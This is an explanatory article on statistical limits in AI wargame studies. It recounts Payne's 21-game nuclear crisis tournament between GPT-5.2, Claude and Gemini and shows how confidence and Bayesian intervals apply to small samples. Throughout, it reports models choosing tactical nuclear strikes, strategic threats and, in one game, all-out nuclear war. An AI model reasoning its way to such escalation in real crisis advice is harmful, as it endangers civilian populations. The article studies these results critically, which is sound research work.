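# Small sample sizes in AI wargame experiments: what a few dozen simulated games can and cannot establish about model behaviour

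## How AI wargames work and what counts as one observation

An AI wargame is a simulated conflict in which language models make the decisions for the opposing sides. A language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it. In a wargame, the text describes a crisis, and the researcher's software reads the continuation as an order, such as to recall the ambassador, mobilise or launch an attack. Researchers run these games mainly to find out how models might behave if governments let them advise or act in a crisis. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites that report as part of the reason for its experiment.

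The public usually sees AI wargame results as percentages. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises and found tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that alarming headlines followed. How far a figure like this describes the models rather than 21 particular games depends on what counts as one observation, which depends on how the games work.

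### How a model plays a state

The software first sends the model a prompt that sets out its role and situation. Rivera and colleagues told each model that it was a military and foreign-policy decision-maker for a nation named after a colour, gave it that nation's goals and rivalries, and did not mention that the world was simulated. Payne's prompts add a leader with a temperament, such as President Alpha, who is cautious and worried about looking weak, or Premier Beta, who is unpredictable and comfortable with risk. A scenario then sets the stakes. In one scenario, mining permits expire after 15 turns and whoever holds more territory at that point takes everything.

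The model then chooses from a menu of actions. Rivera and colleagues offered 27, from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack, and allowed up to three a day plus any number of messages. Payne used an escalation ladder, an ordered list of 30 options from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option has a number for scoring, but Payne shows the models only the verbal descriptions. In both designs, the model has to write out its reasoning before it names an action. In Payne's, it first assesses the situation, then forecasts the opponent's next move, and finally issues a public signal and a private action, which need not match.

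A model keeps no memory between requests, so the software adds earlier events to each new prompt. Rivera and colleagues included earlier actions and their consequences, except for anything a nation wasn't supposed to know. Payne's prompts listed what the opponent announced and what it actually did over the last five turns, and included a longer-lasting record of major betrayals.

Rules then turn the orders into outcomes. In Payne's game, both sides commit at the same time. The side that chose the higher rung gains territory, and it gains more if the gap between the rungs is wide. The fighting wears down both armies. The game ends when one side's territorial lead reaches a fixed limit, when one side surrenders, when both sides launch everything at once, or when the turns run out. Rivera and colleagues gave each action fixed numerical effects and had a separate language model write a summary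 of the consequences, which every nation read the next day.

A game, or run, is one complete play from the opening scenario to an end condition. A turn is one round of a game, and a seat is one model's play of one side in one game. Payne's games have two seats and last up to 40 turns. Rivera and colleagues' games last 14 turns and have eight seats, all held by copies of the same model (self-play).

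### Why two runs from the same prompt differ

Two plays of the same game usually diverge, even from the same starting point. One reason is that the model's words are chosen partly by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a customer-service program is about to name its next action. It has a 64% probability of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking for clarification and 2% of denying the request. Most runs therefore look up the order, but one in five escalates the case from an identical starting point. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even. At half the normal temperature, the probability of looking up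 the order rises to 87%, and at double it falls to 45%.

Runs on commercial services often differ even at a temperature of zero, which should make them identical because the software then always chooses the most probable token. The provider's machines process many customers' requests in batches, and the mix of requests in a batch can slightly alter the rounding in the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference is enough to change which one ranks first.

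One swapped token can matter a good deal, because each token a model generates depends on the ones before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of programs that use language models to repair software. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens of reasoning were the same, but then one run planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

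A wargame has further sources of variation. In Payne's simulation, once a side acts at the nuclear levels, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the software accidentally escalates its order by one to three rungs, and only that side learns that the escalation was unintended. The opponent's replies are also sampled at random. Its move on turn 2 goes into the other side's prompt on turn 3, and the other side's response goes into the opponent's prompt on turn 4.

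Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, isolated this feedback. They had committees of five models discuss a policy question for 20 rounds on a machine set up so that exact reruns gave identical results. When they reworded the scenario without changing its meaning, the discussions drifted apart over the rounds and often ended in different recommendations. In further experiments on commercial services, showing the models 3 past arguments instead of 15 slowed the drift in all four scenarios tested, so the recycled history seems to be one way small differences grow. The models were committee members rather than adversaries, and a wargame's rules could in principle make diverging games converge again. But wargames recycle history in much the same way, and they contain many decision points. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of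 models on office software, found the widest variation on the tasks with the most decision points. On one such task, the same model scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another.

So a single game is one draw from a wide spread of possible games.

### One game, four counts

In an invented example, one model plays both sides, North and South, in a 15-turn game. North orders a nuclear strike on turns 12, 13 and 15, and South never does. If a nuclear strike is the threshold for escalation, how often did the model escalate?

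| Unit | Number in the game | Number with a strike | Escalation rate | What the percentage describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1 | 1 | 100% | Games in which either side struck |
| Seat | 2 | 1 | 50% | Sides that struck at least once |
| Turn | 15 | 3 | 20% | Rounds in which either side struck |
| Decision | 30 | 3 | 10% | Single choices that were strikes |

All four percentages correctly describe the same transcript, and each could be reported as "the model escalated in X% of cases". A reader who sees 100% will picture a model that always uses nuclear weapons, while one who sees 10% will picture a model that almost never does.

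If different models had played North and South, the per-game figure would not describe either model, since one aggressive player is enough to make the whole game count. Per-game figures also depend on how long the games last. If every turn carried a 2% chance of a first strike, about 26% of 15-turn games and about 55% of 40-turn games would contain a strike, even with identical players. Counts of strikes can also include accidents. If North had only made a threat on turn 15 and the software had turned it into a strike, there would still be three turns with a strike but only two decisions to strike.

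In the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues, nuclear actions made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions. That small share still amounted to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation, or about twelve over ten simulations. We can't tell from the average alone whether they all occurred in one game or were spread across most of them.

Some experiments avoid the problem by collecting only one decision per game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) scripts nine rounds of escalating history and asks the model only for its move in the tenth and last, so the unit is clearly a decision. This design measures what a model does once a crisis has reached a certain point, but not how often the model's own play would bring a crisis there.

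### From a count to a rate

Suppose a model plays one side in ten separate games and orders a strike in seven of them. The observed rate is 70% of seats. The true rate, which nobody can observe, is the share the researcher would find by running the same set-up forever, with the same model, prompt, rules and opponent. Sampling error is the difference between the two rates that comes from chance in which games happened to be played.

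Chance can considerably affect the result of ten games. A model with a true strike rate of 50% would strike in seven or more games, or in three or fewer, in about a third of all batches of ten. Two models with the same true rate can therefore come out at seven strikes and three, and a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that one is more aggressive than the other.

A confidence interval puts a range around the observed rate to allow for chance. For seven games out of ten, a common method gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 90%. The 95% means that if many researchers each played a fresh batch of ten games and computed an interval this way, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the effects of a different scenario, a reworded prompt or a badly built game.

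It also assumes that the observations are independent, meaning that no result influenced another and that they share no hidden cause. Ten games started afresh from the same set-up are reasonably close to independent. The 30 decisions in the game between North and South are not independent, because earlier moves influenced later ones. North decided to strike on turn 13 with its turn 12 strike written into the prompt, and South was responding to both strikes. Treating those 30 decisions as 30 separate games would make the interval much narrower than the data justify.

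### Claims that something happens and claims about how often

A single game can still establish an existence claim, a claim that a model can or did behave in some way. In one simulation run by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5, playing the nation Red, reasoned that Purple's new nuclear capability threatened its security and ordered a full nuclear attack. That transcript is enough to show that GPT-3.5 can order a nuclear attack under these instructions, as long as the evidence is sound, for example that the order was the model's own choice and not a simulated accident.

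A frequency claim is about how often a behaviour occurs in a stated set of situations. An example would be "GPT-3.5 orders a nuclear attack in one game out of ten". Such a claim needs a unit of observation, a description of the situations, and enough independent games to keep the sampling error tolerable. The claim that a model *never* does something is also a frequency claim, because it means the rate is zero, and a short run of games without the behaviour is weak evidence for that.

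An experiment can show that a behaviour is possible without showing how common it is. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) nudged a model's internal state during a committee discussion so that its wording changed, then let the discussion run to the end. They followed 15 such changes. Four led to a changed preference or decision, and three of those led to a different final decision. Three out of 15 is 20%, but this does not estimate how often a small change of wording overturns the outcome, because the 15 were not a representative sample of all the changes that might occur. The researchers had intervened at points where two tokens were nearly tied, and had followed up only cases in which the text changed. They present the result as showing that such reversals are possible, and decline to estimate how common they are.

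### Why the samples are small

Long games take a lot of computation and money. Each simulation by Rivera and colleagues needs 112 responses from the eight nations over 14 days, plus daily summaries, and the prompts must include the accumulated history. They stopped at 14 days because a longer game was "too computationally and financially expensive", ran ten simulations for each combination of model and scenario, and called the results a proof of concept. Payne's 21 games generated about 780,000 words of reasoning, about 37,000 per game. An experiment with a fixed history needs only one answer for each observation.

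Habit is probably another reason for the small samples. The format descends from wargames with human players, some of which organisers run only once or twice. That is enough for many of those games. Panda and Reddie locate much of their value in how and why players reach their decisions, which organisers draw out in a discussion afterwards, and a single well-run session can reveal plenty about those decisions. They also point out that games played entirely by language models yield data about language models, not about human judgement. Finding out how a model tends to behave means estimating a rate, which requires more than one or two plays.

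## A tournament of 21 games: the King's College London nuclear crisis study

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, posted *AI Arms and Influence* online in February 2026. Within two weeks, news sites around the world had reported its 95% figure, and it had appeared in an international database of AI incidents. The study is small enough that readers can convert almost every percentage to a count, and the counts often give a different impression.

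The players were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair met six times, for 18 games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for three more. Each model therefore filled 14 of the 42 seats in the 21 games.

### Seven crises, with and without a deadline

Payne wrote seven scenarios, three of which have no deadline. In one, allies watch a territorial dispute to see whether their leader will stand firm. The other two set a rising power against a declining one, with the roles swapped between the two scenarios. Payne ran nine games on these three, and the players knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve games used four scenarios with a fixed end: a race for mineral rights (15 turns), a standoff over a strategic territory (12), an attempt to overthrow the player's government (20) and an expected surprise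 attack (15). In these games, the side with more territory at the deadline won.

Some of these prompts strongly encourage the use of nuclear weapons. Players in the surprise-attack scenario read that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Players facing overthrow read that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that all options must be considered when the alternative is annihilation.

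The two states, Alpha and Beta, resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Alpha was the aggressor in every game, and each model played both sides during the tournament.

Each turn, both models reflect, forecast the opponent's move and then decide, without seeing each other's answers. The reflection covers how credible the opponent has been and how good the model's own forecasts were. Each model's decision prompt includes its reflection and forecast, and the model has to explain how its action fits the forecast.

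Of the ladder's 30 rungs, eight are concessions, one returns all forces to their positions before the crisis, eleven are diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, and ten are nuclear. Among the nuclear rungs, Payne assigns a score of 125 to announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, 450 to a tactical strike (a limited nuclear attack on a military target), 850 to threatening the opponent's cities, and 1000 to all-out nuclear war. Orders that score 125 or more can escalate by accident, and the chance of this rises with the assessed risk of miscalculation.

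*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that the whole tournament lasted 329 turns. With two decisions per turn, the models made about 650 decisions.

### Turning the percentages back into counts

The 95% figure is 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself in the alliance scenario, which ran for all 40 turns without either side going above 125. Payne also reports strategic nuclear threats in 76% of games, or 16 of the 21.

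The paper's percentages for individual models have a different unit. Payne writes, for instance, that Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of games. Claude played 13 games, and no whole number out of 13 rounds to 86%. Twelve out of 14 does, so the unit must be the seat, with Claude's one game against itself counted twice.

| Highest rung reached | Games (of 21) | Seats (of 42) | Claude (of 14) | Gemini (of 14) | GPT-5.2 (of 14) |
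|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) or above | 21 | 41 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical use (450) or above | 20 | 32 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic threat (850) or above | 16 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war (1000) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If 32 seats crossed the tactical threshold in 20 games, both sides crossed it in 12 games and only one side did in the other eight. Strategic threats more often came from one side only. 18 seats made them in 16 games, so both sides made them in just two.

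Payne writes that every game featured nuclear signalling and that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common", although it happened in 20 of the 21 games. The gap is much clearer when counting seats (41 signalling, 32 crossing the threshold) or games in which both sides took the step (20 and 12).

The tactical threshold of 450 was reached in 95% of games and by 76% of seats, but in only roughly 5% to 10% of decisions. In an appendix, Payne counts 28 decisions at or above the threshold that were followed by another turn. Decisions on the last turn of a game could add at most 40, two for each of the 20 games. The total must also be at least 32, because 32 seats crossed the threshold. It is therefore between 32 and 68 of about 650 decisions.

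The number of games with an actual nuclear strike could be slightly lower than 20. Payne defines tactical use as any action scoring 450 or more, but the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats, so a side that jumped straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would count as having used a tactical weapon without firing one. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, though those games may well have included a real strike later.

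### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Pooling all 21 games hides the largest difference in the study, which is how much GPT-5.2's behaviour and results changed when games had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six seats in games without a deadline and in all eight of its seats in games with one. The median of its highest rung per game rose from 175 (moving tactical weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning).

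| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

The table leaves out self-play, where a model can only beat itself. Payne reports that GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. Part of that rise could come from the mix of opponents, since GPT-5.2 played Claude three times in each condition but played Gemini once without a deadline and five times with one. Looking only at the games against Claude avoids this problem, and GPT-5.2 lost all three without a deadline and won all three with one. However, the deadline games also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of the scenario.

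The overall win rates also depend on the mix of open-ended and deadline games. Claude's 67% averages a perfect record in open-ended games and a losing record in deadline games. If Payne had run more deadline games and fewer open-ended ones, Claude might not have come first.

### Three all-out nuclear wars, two of them accidents

All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in deadline games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of a surprise-attack game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised a less severe order. In another surprise-attack game, it ordered a final nuclear warning (950), which the rule raised one rung to 1000. In the overthrow scenario, it ordered several tactical strikes (725) on turn 19, which the rule raised three rungs, the most it allows.

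Only one of the 42 sides, played by Gemini, chose all-out nuclear war. Payne explains this clearly in the text, but the paper's breakdown by model shows 14% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Gemini, because it records the rung each side ended up on, whether or not the model chose it. Some of the paper's notes even describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen the highest rung. A reader who looked only at the percentages would conclude that GPT-5.2 was twice as willing as Gemini to start an all-out nuclear war.

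An online post mocks the claims that such numbers allow with the headline *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* than by AI decisions. The headline is accurate, but it rests on two accidental wars and one that resulted from AI decisions. The ratio also depends directly on the accident probabilities, which Payne set at 5% to 15%. With a 1% chance of an accident, there might well have been no accidental wars.

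Accidents may have affected the tactical counts as well. A one-rung accident is enough to turn a threat against the opponent's forces (350) into a tactical strike (450). Payne reports 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games but doesn't count how many tactical strikes the models chose. Most of the 32 seats probably didn't need an accident to cross the threshold, because many went well past it, but the number that crossed it deliberately could be lower than 32.

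### Where the figures disagree

Several of the study's results appear with different numbers in different places. The most widely repeated of these is how often opponents backed down after a nuclear action. In the main text, Payne gives a rate of 25% across 268 nuclear-level actions, which include signals and threats, and 18% for actions at or above the tactical threshold. An appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14%, for the same threshold. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an article for general readers, applies the 25% to tactical nuclear use alone.

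Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, reported the 25% figure as the response to an enemy's use of nuclear weapons. Live Science, in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, linked it to nuclear threats, which is closer to what the paper measured.

If the 18% and 14% figures are both out of 28, they represent five and four cases of an opponent backing down, a difference of one. The 28 exclude every strike that ended its game, because there was no later turn in which to observe a response, so a strike that won the game outright couldn't count as having made the opponent back down.

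The paper's figures for comebacks are also inconsistent. A table lists comeback victories in 8 of 21 games, or 38%, but the text beside it gives twelve games, or 35%. Twelve of 21 games would be 57%, and 35% would require a total of about 34 games. The text may be left over from an analysis of a larger set including trial games, or it may use a different definition of a comeback, but Payne doesn't explain the difference.

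Other mismatches are smaller. Claude's record without a deadline is 6–0 in the results table and 7–0 in an appendix. The range covering the middle half of Gemini's escalation scores is 338 in one place and 244 in another. One quotation comes from turn 16 of Gemini's self-play game, which a table lists as lasting nine turns. The average game lengths imply 327 turns, two fewer than the university's total. The reasoning totals 780,000 words in the paper and 760,000 in Payne's article.

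The discrepancies that remain in the paper don't affect the main pattern, and small slips are common in a paper with this many statistics. But when a percentage is based on 28 or fewer events, misclassifying one event changes it by several points. Payne published the simulation code and the tournament data, as HotHardware reported in *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study*, so anyone can recount the games to settle these questions.

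### Payne's own limitation

Payne acknowledges in the paper's closing pages that the tournament is small. He writes that it is large enough to show the major patterns but can't give "robust statistical confidence" in every finding. He adds that the scenarios are a small sample of possible crises and that newer models may behave differently. He doesn't say which findings are major patterns and which need more games, and some rest on very little evidence.

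The clearest case is the claim in the paper's abstract that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. The main evidence is a comparison of the three self-play games. Both sides had high credibility in Claude against Claude, which ended in a knockout on turn 7, and in GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2, which ran for 40 turns without a strike. Both sides had low credibility in Gemini against Gemini, which ended in nine turns. Of the two high-credibility games, one was among the shortest in the tournament and the other was one of the two longest. The Claude game shows that two players who believe each other's threats can escalate quickly, but not that credibility was the cause or that this usually happens.

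The aggressor's advantage is also small. The aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, an advantage Payne calls modest but consistent. If one of those ten games had gone the other way, each side would have won nine.

A larger number of events doesn't always help, because most of them may come from one model. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and found that opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. But 241 of those threats came from GPT-5.2, 34 from Claude and ten from Gemini, so the 27% mostly reflects responses to GPT-5.2's threats.

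The absence of concessions has much broader support. None of the three models chose any of the eight concession rungs in about 650 decisions across all seven scenarios. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times. Under Payne's rules, though, the side on the higher rung gains territory, so a concession usually means losing ground immediately. The result therefore shows only how these models behaved in a game that penalises concessions.

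### From 21 games to "AI"

The university's publicity left out the limitation. According to a critical post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* (2026), King's College London first called the study "large-scale" in its headline and later removed the phrase without a notice, though it remains in the page's web address. The phrase describes the amount of text the models produced better than the number of games. The post also estimates from published prices that the whole tournament cost $26 to $29 in model providers' fees. Even if the actual fees were several times higher, they are unlikely to be the reason there were only 21 games. The post itself miscounts the games behind GPT-5.2's reversal, giving three without a deadline and four with one, when there were four and eight.

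Part of the confusion in the press arose because two different results were both 20 out of 21 (95%): the number of games in which both sides signalled and the number with tactical use. King's College London used 95% for threatened strikes, mutual signalling and tactical use on the same page, and it referred to 21 scenarios when there were seven. Computer Weekly, in *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, gave 95% both for launching nuclear strikes and for signalling. Even Panda and Reddie, who note that Payne's paper has more careful caveats than most headlines about it, write that at least one side signalled in 95% of games, when this happened in all of them.

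Other reports changed what the percentages counted or what caused the escalation. Live Science wrote that models used tactical weapons in about 75% of games and made strategic threats in about half. Those numbers are close to the shares of seats, 76% and 43%, so the reporter may have averaged the models' individual rates and reported the result as a share of games. The article also states that no model voluntarily started an all-out nuclear war, which overlooks Gemini's choice to do so. The Jerusalem Post linked unintended escalations in 86% of the simulations to the models' "aggressive impulses". That 86% is the share of games with at least one accident, and the software generated the accidents.

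Some accounts made claims the study could not support. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that language models use nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios, but no humans played Payne's scenarios. The AI-generated entry on the study in the OECD's AI incident monitor is titled *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026). If nuclear war means the top of the escalation ladder, that happened in three games. If it means any tactical nuclear use, "consistently" is still too strong, because GPT-5.2 never crossed that threshold in five of its 14 seats, all in games without a deadline.

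Researchers have also begun to treat the 95% figure as a prediction for other wargames. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, cite it as evidence that the literature predicts near-universal nuclear use, and they were surprised when the models in their own game found ways out of the crisis. Those models wrote their own moves and, at first, set their own goals. Payne's models chose from a fixed menu, in scenarios that specified what they stood to lose, so his result of 20 games out of 21 does not estimate what would happen in a game like League and Dawson's.

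## What the counts from a small tournament imply

If Payne reran his tournament with the same models, pairings and scenarios, he might find tactical nuclear use in 18 games or in all 21, by chance. A count of 20 out of 21 rules out some true rates but is consistent with others. The same is true of the smaller counts behind each model's percentages.

The calculations below treat both games and seats as independent. Seats in the same game can influence each other, so the uncertainty about the seat figures is probably larger than calculated.

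### Three intervals for 20 games out of 21

Most introductory courses teach the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. It takes the observed rate, p̂, and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The standard error estimates how far an observed rate typically lands from the true one, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that captures 95% of a bell curve. For n games, the interval is:

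p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With 20 out of 21, the observed rate is 95.2% and the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 86% to 104%, even though a rate can't exceed 100%.

The normal approximation fails here for two reasons. A bell curve is symmetric, but a count of 20 out of 21 could have been at most one game higher and as many as twenty lower. The formula also calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. Results vary little when the true rate is close to 100%, so an observed rate of 95% produces a small standard error. The approximation therefore excludes a true rate of 80%, even though results would then vary almost twice as much and a count of 20 or more would occur about 6% of the time.

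With 21 games, any count from 18 to 20 pushes the upper end of the interval past 100%. A count of 21 is worse, because the standard error becomes zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains after 21 games.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, fixes the second problem. It goes through every candidate for the true rate, p, and works out the standard error that p itself would produce. It keeps the candidates for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 of those standard errors away:

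|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions, 77% and 99%, are the ends of the interval. The lower end is easy to check. At a true rate of 77.3%, the standard error is 9.1 points, and 1.96 times that is 17.9 points. Adding 17.9 points to 77.3% gives the observed 95.2%.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, does without the bell curve and uses exact probabilities. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly 20 nuclear games out of 21 is 21p²⁰(1 − p), and the chance of 21 is p²¹. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which a count of 20 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

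21p²⁰(1 − p) + p²¹ = 0.025, which gives p = 76.2%

The upper end is the rate at which a count of 20 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p²¹ = 0.025, which gives p = 99.9%

The same methods work for individual models. The table adds Claude's counts from 14 seats (12 tactical crossings and 0 all-out nuclear wars) and a Bayesian interval, which is explained further down.

| Method | 20 of 21 | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
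|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 86% to 104% | 67% to 104% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 77% to 99% | 60% to 96% | 0% to 22% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 76% to 99.9% | 57% to 98% | 0% to 23% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 77% to 99% | 60% to 96% | 0.2% to 22% |

The counts support a looser version of the headline claim. Every usable interval for the true rate lies above three quarters, so tactical nuclear use was the normal outcome in this set-up. But 21 games are too few to distinguish a rate of 95% from 80% or 99%, and at 80%, one game in five would end without tactical nuclear use.

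### How often the intervals are right

The usual way to test an interval method is to simulate data from a known true rate, compute the interval, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of intervals that contain the true rate is the method's coverage. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran this test for language-model evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results). Even with 100 results, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller datasets gave worse coverage. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to their stated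 coverage at every size.

The failures also occur with real data. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for models on a 20-question test of tool use, almost the same size as Payne's tournament. Some of the normal-approximation intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others shrank to a single point.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more methods on small samples while building evalstats, a free program for analysing AI evaluations. With 15 yes-or-no results and true rates from 2% to 98%, average coverage was 69.1% for the normal approximation, 95.6% for Wilson and 98.6% for Clopper–Pearson. In the worst combination of true rate and sample size, coverage was 16.6% for the normal approximation and 90.8% for Wilson.

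Coverage is as low as 16.6% because a tournament with nuclear use in every game produces an interval of exactly 100%, which misses any true rate below that. If the true rate were 98%, about 65% of 21-game tournaments would have nuclear use in every game, so coverage could be no higher than about 35%.

The normal approximation is less bad away from the extremes, but its coverage is erratic. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that for a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 observations, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. Coverage jumps because counts are whole numbers. Twenty-one games can produce only 22 different counts, and therefore only 22 different intervals, so a slight change in the true rate or the number of games can leave the true rate outside one of them. Many textbooks recommend the method only when at least five or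 ten cases of each outcome are expected. Brown and colleagues show that this rule isn't reliable, and Payne's data wouldn't meet it, with only one non-nuclear game.

Researchers agree less about what to use instead. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. Arawjo also chooses Wilson. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Wilson's coverage can drop to 89% with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%, and prefers the Agresti–Coull interval. This method adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the normal approximation. For 20 out of 21, however, it gives 75% to 101%, and the upper limit is again impossible. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

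For wargames, the choice among these intervals matters little. Their lower ends for 20 out of 21 range only from about 75% to 80%, while each interval is roughly 20 to 25 points wide. Reporting any of them would be much better than reporting none, which is still the norm. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics. Arawjo's program does not report statistics for fewer than 15 observations, and each of Payne's models has only 14 seats.

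### A Bayesian interval and its prior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate seemed before the data came in. Updating the prior with the observed counts gives a posterior distribution, and a 95% Bayesian interval contains 95% of its probability. If one accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside that interval. Readers often mistakenly interpret an ordinary 95% confidence interval the same way.

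When each game either shows the behaviour or doesn't, a common prior is a beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, act roughly like counts of imaginary earlier games with and without the behaviour. After s real games with the behaviour and f without it, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + s and b + f, and its average is (a + s)/(a + b + s + f).

Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and has the same effect as adding one imaginary game of each kind. For Payne's 20 and 1, the posterior has parameters 21 and 2, an average of 91%, and a 95% interval of 77% to 99%, almost the same as Wilson's. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes the Jeffreys prior as a commonly used option. That prior adds only half a game of each kind and gives an interval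 of about 80% to 99.5%.

Those two priors are meant to express ignorance. Someone who follows military AI might start with actual expectations, and at 21 games these can change the answer considerably:

| Prior | Average estimate after 20 of 21 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1 and 1) | 91% | 77% to 99% |
| Expects nuclear use in about half of games (5 and 5) | 81% | 65% to 92% |
| Expects nuclear use in about 90% of games (9 and 1) | 94% | 83% to 99% |

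The person in the second row started with a fairly mild view, worth only ten imaginary games, but their interval still excludes the observed 95%. With ten times the data, 200 nuclear games out of 210, their average estimate would be 93%, close to the 95% for someone who started with the uniform prior.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior because an informative one can be arbitrary and introduce bias. That is a sensible default for a published figure, but it leaves out whatever else people know, such as how strongly the scenario prompts encouraged nuclear use. A study of this size could report the result under two or three priors to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

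### When a behaviour never appears

Several of the study's most striking results are counts of zero. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in its 14 seats, which Payne describes as a "bright red line" and a ceiling that "appears learned". No model made a concession, and he suggests that training may let models learn to escalate but not to capitulate. In both cases, he treats an action that never occurred in the sample as one the models would never, or almost never, take.

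How high the true rate could still be follows from a short calculation. If a behaviour has a true rate of p per game, each game has a chance of 1 − p of passing without it, and n independent games all pass without it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a run of zeros would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. They credit it to Hanley (1983) and state it for samples above 30, so the exact formula is better for a tournament of this size.

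Payne's tournament had no concessions in 21 games, which gives a 95% upper limit of 13% on the share of games with a concession (the rule of three gives 14%). A model pair that made a concession in one game out of eight would still have about a 6% chance of producing that result. Applying the rule of three to all 650 or so decisions gives a limit of about 0.5% of decisions, but that figure is too low because decisions within a game aren't independent.

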